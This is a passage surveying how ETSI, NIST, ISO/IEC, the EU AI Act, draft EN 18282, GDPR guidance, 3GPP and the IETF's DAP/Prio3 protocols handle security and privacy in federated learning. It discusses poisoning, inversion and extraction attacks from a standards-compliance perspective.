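ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) covers any AI system intended for real use. It is based on the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the government wanted ETSI to develop into a global standard. ETSI first published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and adopted the European Standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

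ETSI's April version listed 21 outside documents, including guidance from Google and Cisco, as necessary for applying it. The European Standard cites them only as background, so a company can now conform without following them.

The standard groups 13 principles into five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle contains provisions, which are requirements if they use the word "shall" and recommendations if they use "should". For example, the standard requires developers and operators to have a tested recovery plan, but only recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. An operator could therefore comply without keeping an earlier copy of the model.

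ETSI has also written guidance on assessing conformity (TS 104 216) and a companion report with examples, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

### Who is responsible for a federated keyboard

ETSI assigns most provisions to developers, system operators or data custodians. Developers create or adapt the model. System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control the data's permissions and integrity, or set the policies for its use. The standard mainly aims to protect two further groups, end-users and "affected entities". One organisation can have several roles.

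For a keyboard like Gboard, Google is the developer. It is also the system operator because it maintains the model, even though the phones that run the model are not Google's infrastructure.

The data custodian is harder to identify. Google decides which examples the phones may use and which programs may process them, so it sets the policies. But the user can control permissions on the phone, and someone with full control of it can change the training data. ETSI's definition includes individuals, so on a literal reading, each of the 8.5 million phones that contributed to the Japanese model could have had its own data custodian.

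That reading leads to absurd results. For example, someone who types messages would have to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, as data custodians must. It is more sensible to treat Google as the custodian, but then the custodian cannot vouch for the integrity of the data. The operator should state this limitation in its documentation rather than assume that assigning the role resolves it.

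The roles are easier to assign in a cross-silo project. Each hospital is the custodian of its own records, and a hospital that trains the model locally and helps decide how it works is probably also a developer. The partners can divide the remaining duties by contract.

### Four provisions applied to the keyboard

**Threat modelling (5.1.3-1).** Developers and operators shall analyse threats, and their analysis should address data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. ETSI defines model inversion as inferring information about the training data from the model's outputs. Gradient inversion uses a client's update, which is not an output in this sense. Google could therefore discuss all three named attacks and still omit gradient inversion, the attack most specific to federated learning. The list only gives examples, though, and the general duty to analyse threats covers gradient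 inversion too.

Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires developers, operators and custodians to check and sanitise data, and to do so again when the model changes through continuous learning. The duty depends on their access to the data and on where it is stored. In the older Gboard system, Google had no access to the raw data, so it could meet the provision only by running checks on the phone, which an attacker who controls the phone can bypass. Google's newer system could check the uploaded examples inside the trusted execution environment, but a well-made poisoned example may still look normal.

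**Separate environments (5.2.2-3).** This provision requires training data to be present only in the training and development environments, unless it comes from public sources. A federated keyboard trains on private data that stays on phones in everyday use. To comply, Google would have to argue that the isolated part of the phone that stores the examples and runs the training program counts as a training environment. That argument is reasonable, but the provision also requires technical controls to separate that environment and limit access to it, and the phone's owner may be able to remove those controls.

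Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components so that others can verify the components they receive. This is useful for a finished model, provided that an attacker who takes over the download server cannot also replace the published hash.

Hashes could also expose the inconsistent models in Pasquini and colleagues' attack, but only if every client sees the same hash. The provision does not require a public list of hashes. For the Japanese training run, such a list would have needed 3,000 entries, one for each round.

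Other provisions assume that the developer controls access to the model. A developer who offers outsiders an interface to a model shall apply controls against attacks through it, such as ETSI's example, a limit on the query rate. An app that runs offline cannot rely on such a limit if its user controls the phone. Where a model's weights could be confidential, developers shall give them "proportionate protections". That could mean an encrypted file or a TEE. An assessor would have to decide whether encryption is enough when a free tool may be able to read the decrypted model from memory.

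Operators must tell users where and how their data will be used, accessed and stored, including whether it will be used to retrain the model. For Google's newer system, that explanation has to mention the encrypted uploads, because it would be false to say that data never leaves the phone.

### ETSI's reports on threats and remedies

Three other ETSI documents provide background to these requirements. One of them, *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), sorts attacks by whether they make a model do the wrong thing (for example, accept an altered picture in a face check), learn the wrong thing (from a poisoned update) or reveal something it should not (a patient's record).

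ETSI also warns that undoing the effect of malicious data is extremely difficult without substantial retraining, which takes large amounts of reliable data. Retraining is even harder in federated learning because the operator does not hold the data. To retrain the Japanese keyboard model on the older system, Google would have needed millions of phones to take part again, and some of the same malicious phones might have returned.

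ETSI's *Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) includes federated learning in its general diagram of how developers train and use models. Several entities receive the global model and send back changes to its parameters. According to the report, poisoning is most dangerous when the data changes over time and the developer updates the model often to keep up. Both conditions apply to a keyboard app. If the data is stable and updates are rare, a large and representative test set should reveal poisoning that lowers accuracy. ETSI also suggests testing each class separately, because an attack on one class may hardly change the overall score.

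The remedies are less suitable for federated learning. ETSI recommends protecting the data supply chain and cleaning the training data, but concedes that protecting the supply chain can be infeasible when attackers are active. A federated server cannot clean the training data because it has no access to them. The report also does not explain how to filter clients' updates. None of its 96 references has federated learning in its title, and the list does not include Krum or the secure aggregation protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues.

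The report also appears to contain an error that matters for on-device models. It distinguishes remedies that modify the model from those that leave it unchanged, then states that only the first kind is possible when the developer cannot update a deployed model. The opposite must be true, because a developer who can no longer change a model has to rely on measures around it, such as checking the inputs.

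ETSI's *Problem Statement* (2025) notes that a TEE can protect the core of a system better but may be slower than ordinary processors or graphics chips. Wang, Shi and colleagues' measurements of language models in TrustZone support this.

The same report describes a way of leaking training data that federated projects could easily overlook. An attacker with some knowledge of the model's parameters can hide information in bits that the model does not need. A malicious training program that stored one bit in each of 10 million parameters could hide 1.25 megabytes of private text in the finished model, and the model's accuracy might hardly change. In plain federated averaging, combining many clients' updates would scramble the hidden text, but a model trained by a single institution lacks this protection.

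### NIST's classification of attacks

The US standards institute NIST published a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, numbered AI 100-2, in March 2025. The report defines terms but sets no requirements. ETSI's European Standard still cites the 2023 edition.

NIST distinguishes attackers partly by what they control. Someone who changes training examples controls data, while a client that sends a malicious update in federated learning has some control over the model. NIST calls the second attack model poisoning and says it can ruin a model's accuracy or plant a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that model poisoning was much more effective against federated learning than attacks that only poison the training data.

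Data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference and model extraction all count as privacy attacks. Extraction usually harms the developer rather than the people in the training data, but a copied model also makes the other three attacks easier. NIST describes extraction mainly as an attack on online services through repeated queries. Copying an unencrypted model file out of an app is much simpler and needs different defences.

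The report warns that a determined attacker can design model-poisoning updates that satisfy a robust aggregation rule. It also warns that clipping and differential privacy reduce poisoning attacks without stopping them, and usually lower accuracy. The PoisonedFL results support the first warning, although tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that the problem matters much less to an operator who can keep fake clients out.

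NIST also notes that differential privacy does not protect against model extraction, so a developer who wants to protect both the training data and the model needs a separate defence for each.

### What a claim of differential privacy should include

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226), published in March 2025, helps buyers and developers judge claims of differential privacy. An evaluator has to know the value of ε, the unit of privacy (what the guarantee protects as one record), and whom users have to trust with the raw data. The software must also implement the mathematics correctly, and ordinary security must protect the data until the software adds noise.

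For instance, two keyboard developers could both claim an ε of 2, although one protects each user's entire contribution and the other protects only each message. Readers can't tell these claims apart unless the developers state whether the guarantee covers a user or a message.

Google's published figures for Gboard pass this first test because they give ε, δ and the unit (the user). Evaluators also have to ask who adds the noise, since that determines whether users must trust the server operator or TEE hardware.

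Implementation errors can break a privacy guarantee even when its proof is correct. For example, computers store numbers with limited precision, so the random noise they produce has gaps, and an attacker can sometimes use these gaps to rule out possible values of the original data. An evaluator who reads only the proof will miss this problem. NIST does not set a single ε as safe for every purpose. This is sensible, but it leaves a hospital or regulator to choose its own limit.

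### The ISO/IEC drafts

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have been preparing two guides. ISO/IEC 27090 covers how to recognise and reduce security threats to AI systems throughout a system's life. ISO/IEC 27091 does the same for privacy risks in AI systems and machine learning models.

In May 2026, the European draft standard discussed below still cited 27090 as a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote on a text. Its companion document on privacy was also a draft in 2025. Both documents offer guidance, so even after publication they would be a weak basis for certifying a product. Their definitions may have more influence, because the European draft adapts 27090's definitions of data poisoning and model theft.

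### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike these standards, the EU's AI Act is law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

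The article applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products such as medical devices and machinery that already need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws. The second is AI for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and some kinds of biometric identification.

Many of the systems described so far fall outside both groups. A keyboard that predicts the next word is not on the list. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the entry on credit scoring, so the banks' joint project would normally be exempt. It also exempts biometric checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as the face login in the finance app that Ren and colleagues attacked. But a tool like the Swedish one, which predicts which heart failure patients will return to hospital, would probably count as a medical device,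 so it could be high-risk.

The EU has postponed these duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. Article 15 will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The Act's wording also leaves some doubt about federated learning. It describes model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", which fits a backdoored public model that a developer downloads. A malicious update in federated learning is not a pre-trained component in the usual sense, although the general duty to resist manipulation would still cover it.

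The duty in Article 15 concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties". It is best read as covering a hospital that joins a project and sends a backdoored update, because the hospital has permission to take part but not to sabotage the model. A provider that runs the server and reconstructs its clients' data is not a third party, so Article 15 does little to protect clients from the provider, and they have to rely on data protection law.

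The Act places most responsibility on the provider, defined as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Phone owners therefore do not take on a deployer's duties when their phones train a model, which avoids the confusion over ETSI's data custodians. If several hospitals train a model together and each puts it into service under its own name, they might all be providers.

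### The harmonised cybersecurity standard

Companies can show that they meet Article 15 by following a harmonised standard. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. ETSI's EN 304 223 does not have this status. Its Estonian catalogue entry lists "None" under directives or regulations.

The standard intended for this purpose is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. It comes from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work on AI through a joint committee. They sent the draft to their national members for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in the catalogue. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. If CEN and CENELEC meet that date and the citation follows promptly, providers of the listed uses will have less than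 eleven months to apply the standard before their duties begin.

The draft is much more specific than ETSI's baseline. It has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack listed in Article 15. Its testing requirements cover resistance to poisoning, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. An assessor needs this information to test whether a system "shall resist poisoning", but how useful the clauses are will depend on whether the criteria contain measurable limits. For a federated system, the most important number would be the share of clients that the tester may control, because Krum may pass when that share is 5% and fail when it is 20%.

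CEN-CENELEC define model poisoning more broadly than the AI Act does. Their definition includes manipulating parameters and training processes, so it covers a malicious client's update. They count reconstructing training data as a confidentiality attack, and copying a model through direct access as model theft, which covers reading a model from a phone.

| Attack | NIST AI 100-2 | ETSI EN 304 223 | Draft EN 18282 |
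|---|---|---|---|
| Client trains on mislabelled data | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Client writes a harmful update | Model poisoning | No separate term | Model poisoning |
| Server reconstructs data from an update | Data reconstruction | Outside the definition of model inversion | Confidentiality attack |
| Phone owner copies the model | Model extraction | Duty to protect confidential weights | Model theft |

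The entry for reconstruction is less certain than the others. According to a note in the draft, confidentiality attacks exploit observable outputs, responses or interfaces. An update could count as a response to the server's request for training, but the note probably refers to responses to users' queries. No heading in the draft mentions federated learning. A sentence confirming that updates are included would remove the doubt.

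The draft excludes most conventional cybersecurity, though it partly covers models that run malicious code when loaded, a problem similar to the flaw in NVIDIA FLARE's message format. An operator would still need other standards for logins, network links and most software flaws.

The draft also lets providers substitute another technique when one is not reasonably attainable for their type of system, if they justify the choice in their technical documentation. A provider that uses secure aggregation could explain that it cannot inspect individual updates and instead uses cryptographic proofs to limit their length. An assessor should then ask what happens when a malicious update stays within the permitted length.

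### Whether updates and models are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a phone keyboard if the operator processes personal data, even though Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply. The messages on the phone are clearly personal data. Whether the model updates and the finished model are too depends on what someone could recover from them.

*Opinion 28/2024* of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must make it very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it or obtain such data through queries. The assessment has to consider all the means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

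In a July 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data protection authority had argued instead that a large language model does not store personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and turns them into statistical relationships. On that view, storing the model is not processing personal data, though handling its inputs and outputs can be. Researchers have recovered training records from some models and updates and failed with others. The Board's approach fits this evidence better than a general rule based on how a model represents text, which cannot account for the difference.

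In 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a briefing on federated learning. It warned that model updates can leak information about the training data, so they are not anonymous just because the original data stays on the device. The Swedish data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion about the two healthcare providers in 2023.

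Given the attacks described earlier, whether updates pass the Board's test for anonymity depends on the system. Updates from a small network trained on tables of patient data are hard to call anonymous because of Diana and colleagues' attack. An update from a large image network trained on big batches might pass if the server cannot alter the model. With secure aggregation, the operator can argue that it sees only a sum over thousands of people, but it would have to show that it cannot isolate one client by sending out inconsistent models.

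Differential privacy can also provide evidence that a model is anonymous. The lowest ε that Google reported for Gboard would support that claim for a keyboard model. The highest would prove little by itself, so the operator would also need test results for membership inference and reconstruction. The Board expects this kind of documentation, and authorities may treat a model as personal data if the operator cannot provide it.

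The Board also says that a model open to an unknown number of people needs to withstand more thorough testing than one that only a company's employees can use. A model in a popular app needs the more thorough testing, even if the developer has encrypted it, because anyone can install the app. If a regulator later finds that the developer trained the model unlawfully, it can order the developer to delete the model, but the developer cannot delete copies that people have already extracted.

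## Protocol standards for telecom networks and private aggregation

A protocol specification defines the messages that machines exchange and the checks they must make, so that equipment from different manufacturers can work together. One such specification, for 5G networks, controls who may take part in federated learning. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops standards for the internet, has been drafting another for adding up values from many devices without revealing any individual value to any server.

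### Federated learning inside a 5G network

3GPP, a partnership of seven standards organisations including ETSI, writes the specifications for mobile networks. The core of a 5G network consists of programs called network functions. One of them, the network data analytics function (NWDAF), analyses network data and makes predictions for other functions. An operator can run several NWDAFs in different areas, and 3GPP's *6.2C Federated Learning among Multiple NWDAFs* describes how they can train a model together without moving their input data to one place.

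The clients here are parts of the network, not customers' phones. For apps that train on phones, 3GPP's *5.46.2 Member UE selection assistance functionality for application operation* describes a service that helps the app's operator choose suitable phones.

The security rules are in the normative Annex X of 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (TS 33.501, version 19.5.0, Release 19, January 2026). Clause X.9 covers the choice of participants, X.10 covers stored models, and X.12 covers vertical federated learning. A contract should cite the edition published by one of 3GPP's partner organisations, because 3GPP provides its own copy only for development work.

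### How a server finds and enlists clients

The rules for participants grew out of 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023), which recommended a procedure based on the network's central register of functions:

1. Each NWDAF registers the types of analysis it supports, whether it can act as a server or a client, and which vendors' equipment it can share models with.
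2. The server searches the register for clients that support the analysis it wants to train.
3. The server asks the register for an access token, a signed digital permit, and names the type of analysis.
4. The register checks whether the server may enlist that client for that analysis. If so, it issues a token that names the analysis.
5. The server sends the token with its request, and the client checks the token before it starts training.

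A client needs no token of its own. 3GPP treats it as implicitly authorised because it can join only if an authorised server selects it. One proposal in the study would have required each client to list the servers it accepts for each type of analysis. 3GPP instead chose a vendor-based check and left finer checks to the client. This takes less upkeep, but a compromised server from an accepted vendor could pass the register's check.

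Clause X.12 extends the idea to vertical learning, for example between an operator that knows a customer's signal quality and an outside company that knows how often the customer's video froze. When the operator's NWDAF asks the company to take part, a gateway checks the analysis and company named in the request against those in the token. An assessor could test this by using a valid token to request an analysis the token doesn't name and checking whether the gateway refuses.

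### How the network protects stored models

An NWDAF can place a trained model in a separate storage function for others to use. According to the 2023 study, the network cannot fully trust this storage, since an attacker who took it over could read the models. 3GPP therefore recommended encrypting the models unless the training function and the storage belong to the same system, vendor and operator security domain.

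Under clause X.10, the function that trained the model gives the storage a list of the functions allowed to retrieve the model. The storage accepts changes to this list only from the function that stored the model. It sends the model's address to a requesting function only if that function has a valid token and is on the list. The requesting function then downloads and decrypts the file.

3GPP leaves the download and decryption methods to manufacturers. An assessor can test whether the storage denies access to an unlisted function, but needs other documents to judge the encryption.

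### What authorisation does not stop

3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System* already required in Release 18 that all network functions support mutually authenticated TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites. Each side proves its identity to the other, and nobody on the link can read the messages or alter them unnoticed. Operators may protect the link by other means instead.

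| Attacker | Protection |
|---|---|
| Eavesdropper between two functions | Encrypted connection |
| Outsider posing as a network function | Proof of identity and access tokens |
| Function that requests a model without permission | Token and list of permitted functions |
| Intruder in the model storage | Encryption by the manufacturer's method, if required |
| Authorised client that sends a poisoned update | No check on the update's content |
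| Authorised server that reconstructs training data | No protection against the server reading updates |

The study warned that an unauthorised client could damage the shared model and that an unauthorised group could infer training data from a client's local model. It recognised these harms only where the participant lacks authorisation, but an intruder who takes over a legitimate NWDAF can do both with a valid identity. If five NWDAFs had equal weight, the intruder could replace the shared model by scaling its update by a factor of only five.

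3GPP considered a related problem in another part of the study, on network functions that behave abnormally. It noted that trust in a function can become invalid even after the network has authenticated and authorised it. 3GPP considered using NWDAFs to detect such functions but decided not to write any requirements on the subject.

Later work still focuses on access. Draft text for a 3GPP Release 19 study covers the retrieval of models used to locate phones and the authorisation of participants in vertical federated learning. The resulting clause X.12 protects training messages with the existing connection security, which does not detect whether the results being sent are poisoned.

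### Other documents for mobile and connected devices

ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (TR 104 051, 2025) organises threats by what the operator uses the model for. The uses it covers are monitoring, networks that repair or optimise themselves, and managed services such as sorting fault reports. This helps an operator work out the consequences of an attack. For instance, a poisoned anomaly detector might treat an intruder's traffic as normal, while a poisoned load-balancing model might send too many phones to one mast.

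The report is informative, and none of its headings mentions federated learning. ETSI defines poisoning as manipulating training data, so the definition excludes a client that trains on correct data and then alters its update. A broader category, attacks on the AI supply chain, includes manipulation of the model.

ETSI also compares ways to send finished models to phones. The network's signalling channel offers encryption and protection against tampering, but large models could crowd out the messages that keep calls and connections working. Sending a 40-megabyte model to a million phones would put 40 terabytes through that channel.

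oneM2M, a partnership that writes standards for connected devices, goes further in its report TR-0077. It makes the program that combines updates responsible for robustness against malicious clients. However, its example of a suitable technique is secure aggregation, which makes malicious updates harder to filter.

The internet-draft *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G* (Sarikaya and Schott, 2025) summarises 3GPP's work and suggests topics for the IETF, including the privacy of information that helps an app choose phones for training. It calls for a threat model but does not supply one. Its claim that radio control messages are unprotected is too broad, because TS 33.501 specifies encryption and integrity protection for them once the phone and network have set up security. Anyone can submit an internet-draft, and this one has no official standing and expired in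 November 2025.

### Adding up values on two servers

The IETF's Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) uses two servers run by different organisations. Each client splits its value between them, which avoids the masks that clients must share with each other in single-server secure aggregation.

The calculations come from a companion draft on verifiable distributed aggregation functions. Its Prio3 family computes counts, sums and histograms. Prio3 builds on Prio, a system that Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh published in 2017. A DAP task runs as follows:

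1. The client splits its value and a proof of validity into two shares. It encrypts one for each server and sends both to the first server, called the leader.
2. The leader forwards the second share to the other server, the helper, which alone can decrypt it.
3. The servers exchange short messages to check the proof, and discard the report if the check fails.
4. Each server adds up its shares of the valid reports.
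5. Once the batch has reached an agreed minimum size, the servers send their encrypted totals to the collector, the party that wants the result. The collector adds the two totals together.

### An example with one number

Suppose a phone reports how many calls it dropped today, as a number from 0 to 7, and it dropped 5. In binary, 5 is 101, meaning one 4, no 2 and one 1. The phone splits each binary digit into two random-looking numbers that add up to it modulo 97.

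| | Digit worth 4 | Digit worth 2 | Digit worth 1 | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Server A's share | 30 | 45 | 60 | 76 |
| Server B's share | 68 | 52 | 38 | 26 |

Server A calculates 4 × 30 + 2 × 45 + 60 = 270, which wraps to 76. Server B gets 26 in the same way. The two results add up to 102, which wraps to 5, but neither server can learn anything about the phone's answer from its own result alone.

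If a second phone reports 3, its combined shares might be 20 and 80. Server A's total is then 96 and Server B's is 106, which wraps to 9. The collector adds 96 and 9 to get 105, which wraps to 8, the correct sum.

The answers stay private as long as one server is honest, but both must be honest for the total to be correct. A server that secretly added 10 to its share would change the result from 8 to 18.

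### How the proof works

The servers must check that each hidden digit *b* is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when *b*² − *b* = 0 modulo 97. They cannot square a number they hold only in shares, so the client does part of the calculation.

The client chooses a polynomial *W* that equals a random number at position 0 and the three digits at positions 1, 2 and 3. It then calculates

$$P(X)=W(X)^2-W(X) \pmod{97}$$

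and sends each server a share of *P*. If the digits are valid, *P* is zero at positions 1, 2 and 3. The servers check this on their shares, using random weights so that errors cannot cancel out.

They must also check that the client calculated *P* honestly. They pick a position *r*, other than 1, 2 or 3, that the client could not predict, and reveal only their shares of *W*(*r*) and *P*(*r*). If *P*(*r*) differs from *W*(*r*)² − *W*(*r*), the client cheated. The random number at position 0 ensures that *W*(*r*) reveals nothing about the digits.

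A false *P* could match the correct one at no more than six positions, because both have degree at most six. With a modulus of 97, a cheat might pass this test about 6% of the time. Real systems use moduli of around 2<sup>64</sup> or more, so the chance is negligible.

Suppose an attacker wants to add 60 to the total and puts 60 in place of the last digit. Since 60² − 60 = 3,540 leaves 48 after wrapping, the proof fails and the servers discard the report. But an attacker whose phone dropped no calls can still report 7 with a valid proof, because the servers check only that the answer is possible and cannot verify that it is true.

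The proof thus limits each false report to an error of 7. If 50 of 1,000 phones report 7 instead of 0, the total is 350 too high, which raises the average by 0.35, for example from 0.5 to 0.85.

False clients threaten privacy here, as they do in single-server secure aggregation. A minimum batch size does not protect a client's report if an attacker supplied all the others and can see the result. DAP lets operators authenticate clients but does not require it. 3GPP's procedures identify every participant but, unlike DAP, do not check what it contributes.

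### Status, deployments and long updates

Both documents were still drafts in autumn 2025. The IETF's working group on privacy-preserving measurement was preparing DAP as a proposed internet standard. The functions, including Prio3, come from a cryptography group in the IETF's sister research organisation, whose publications are informational. Different drafts of DAP may be incompatible, so a contract should name the exact version. Compliance is voluntary, as with ITU-T Recommendations.

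An earlier version of Prio collected statistics from Apple and Google's COVID-19 exposure notification system. Mozilla, in partnership with the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, used DAP in a 2024 Firefox experiment to measure the effect of advertisements. Both projects collected short statistics rather than model updates.

Prio3 can also add up lists of numbers, so it could in principle be used for federated learning, but the amount of data grows quickly with the size of the update. For an update with 10 million parameters of 16 bits each, the client has to split 160 million bits into secret shares. At 16 bytes per share, one server's part takes up 2.56 gigabytes, while the other server can generate its part from a short seed. Without protection, the same update would take up 20 megabytes.

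The range check is also a poor substitute for norm clipping, because it applies to each parameter separately. If the check lets each parameter change by up to 0.01, an attacker could submit an update with 10 million parameters and a length of about 32, even if honest updates have a length of 1.

PINE, which Rothblum and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses two servers to check that the Euclidean norm of the whole update is within a limit. They report that it adds only a few per cent to the communication for updates with many values, whereas earlier methods multiplied it by 16 to 32. This would make private aggregation of model updates much more practical, but a backdoor update within the limit would still pass.
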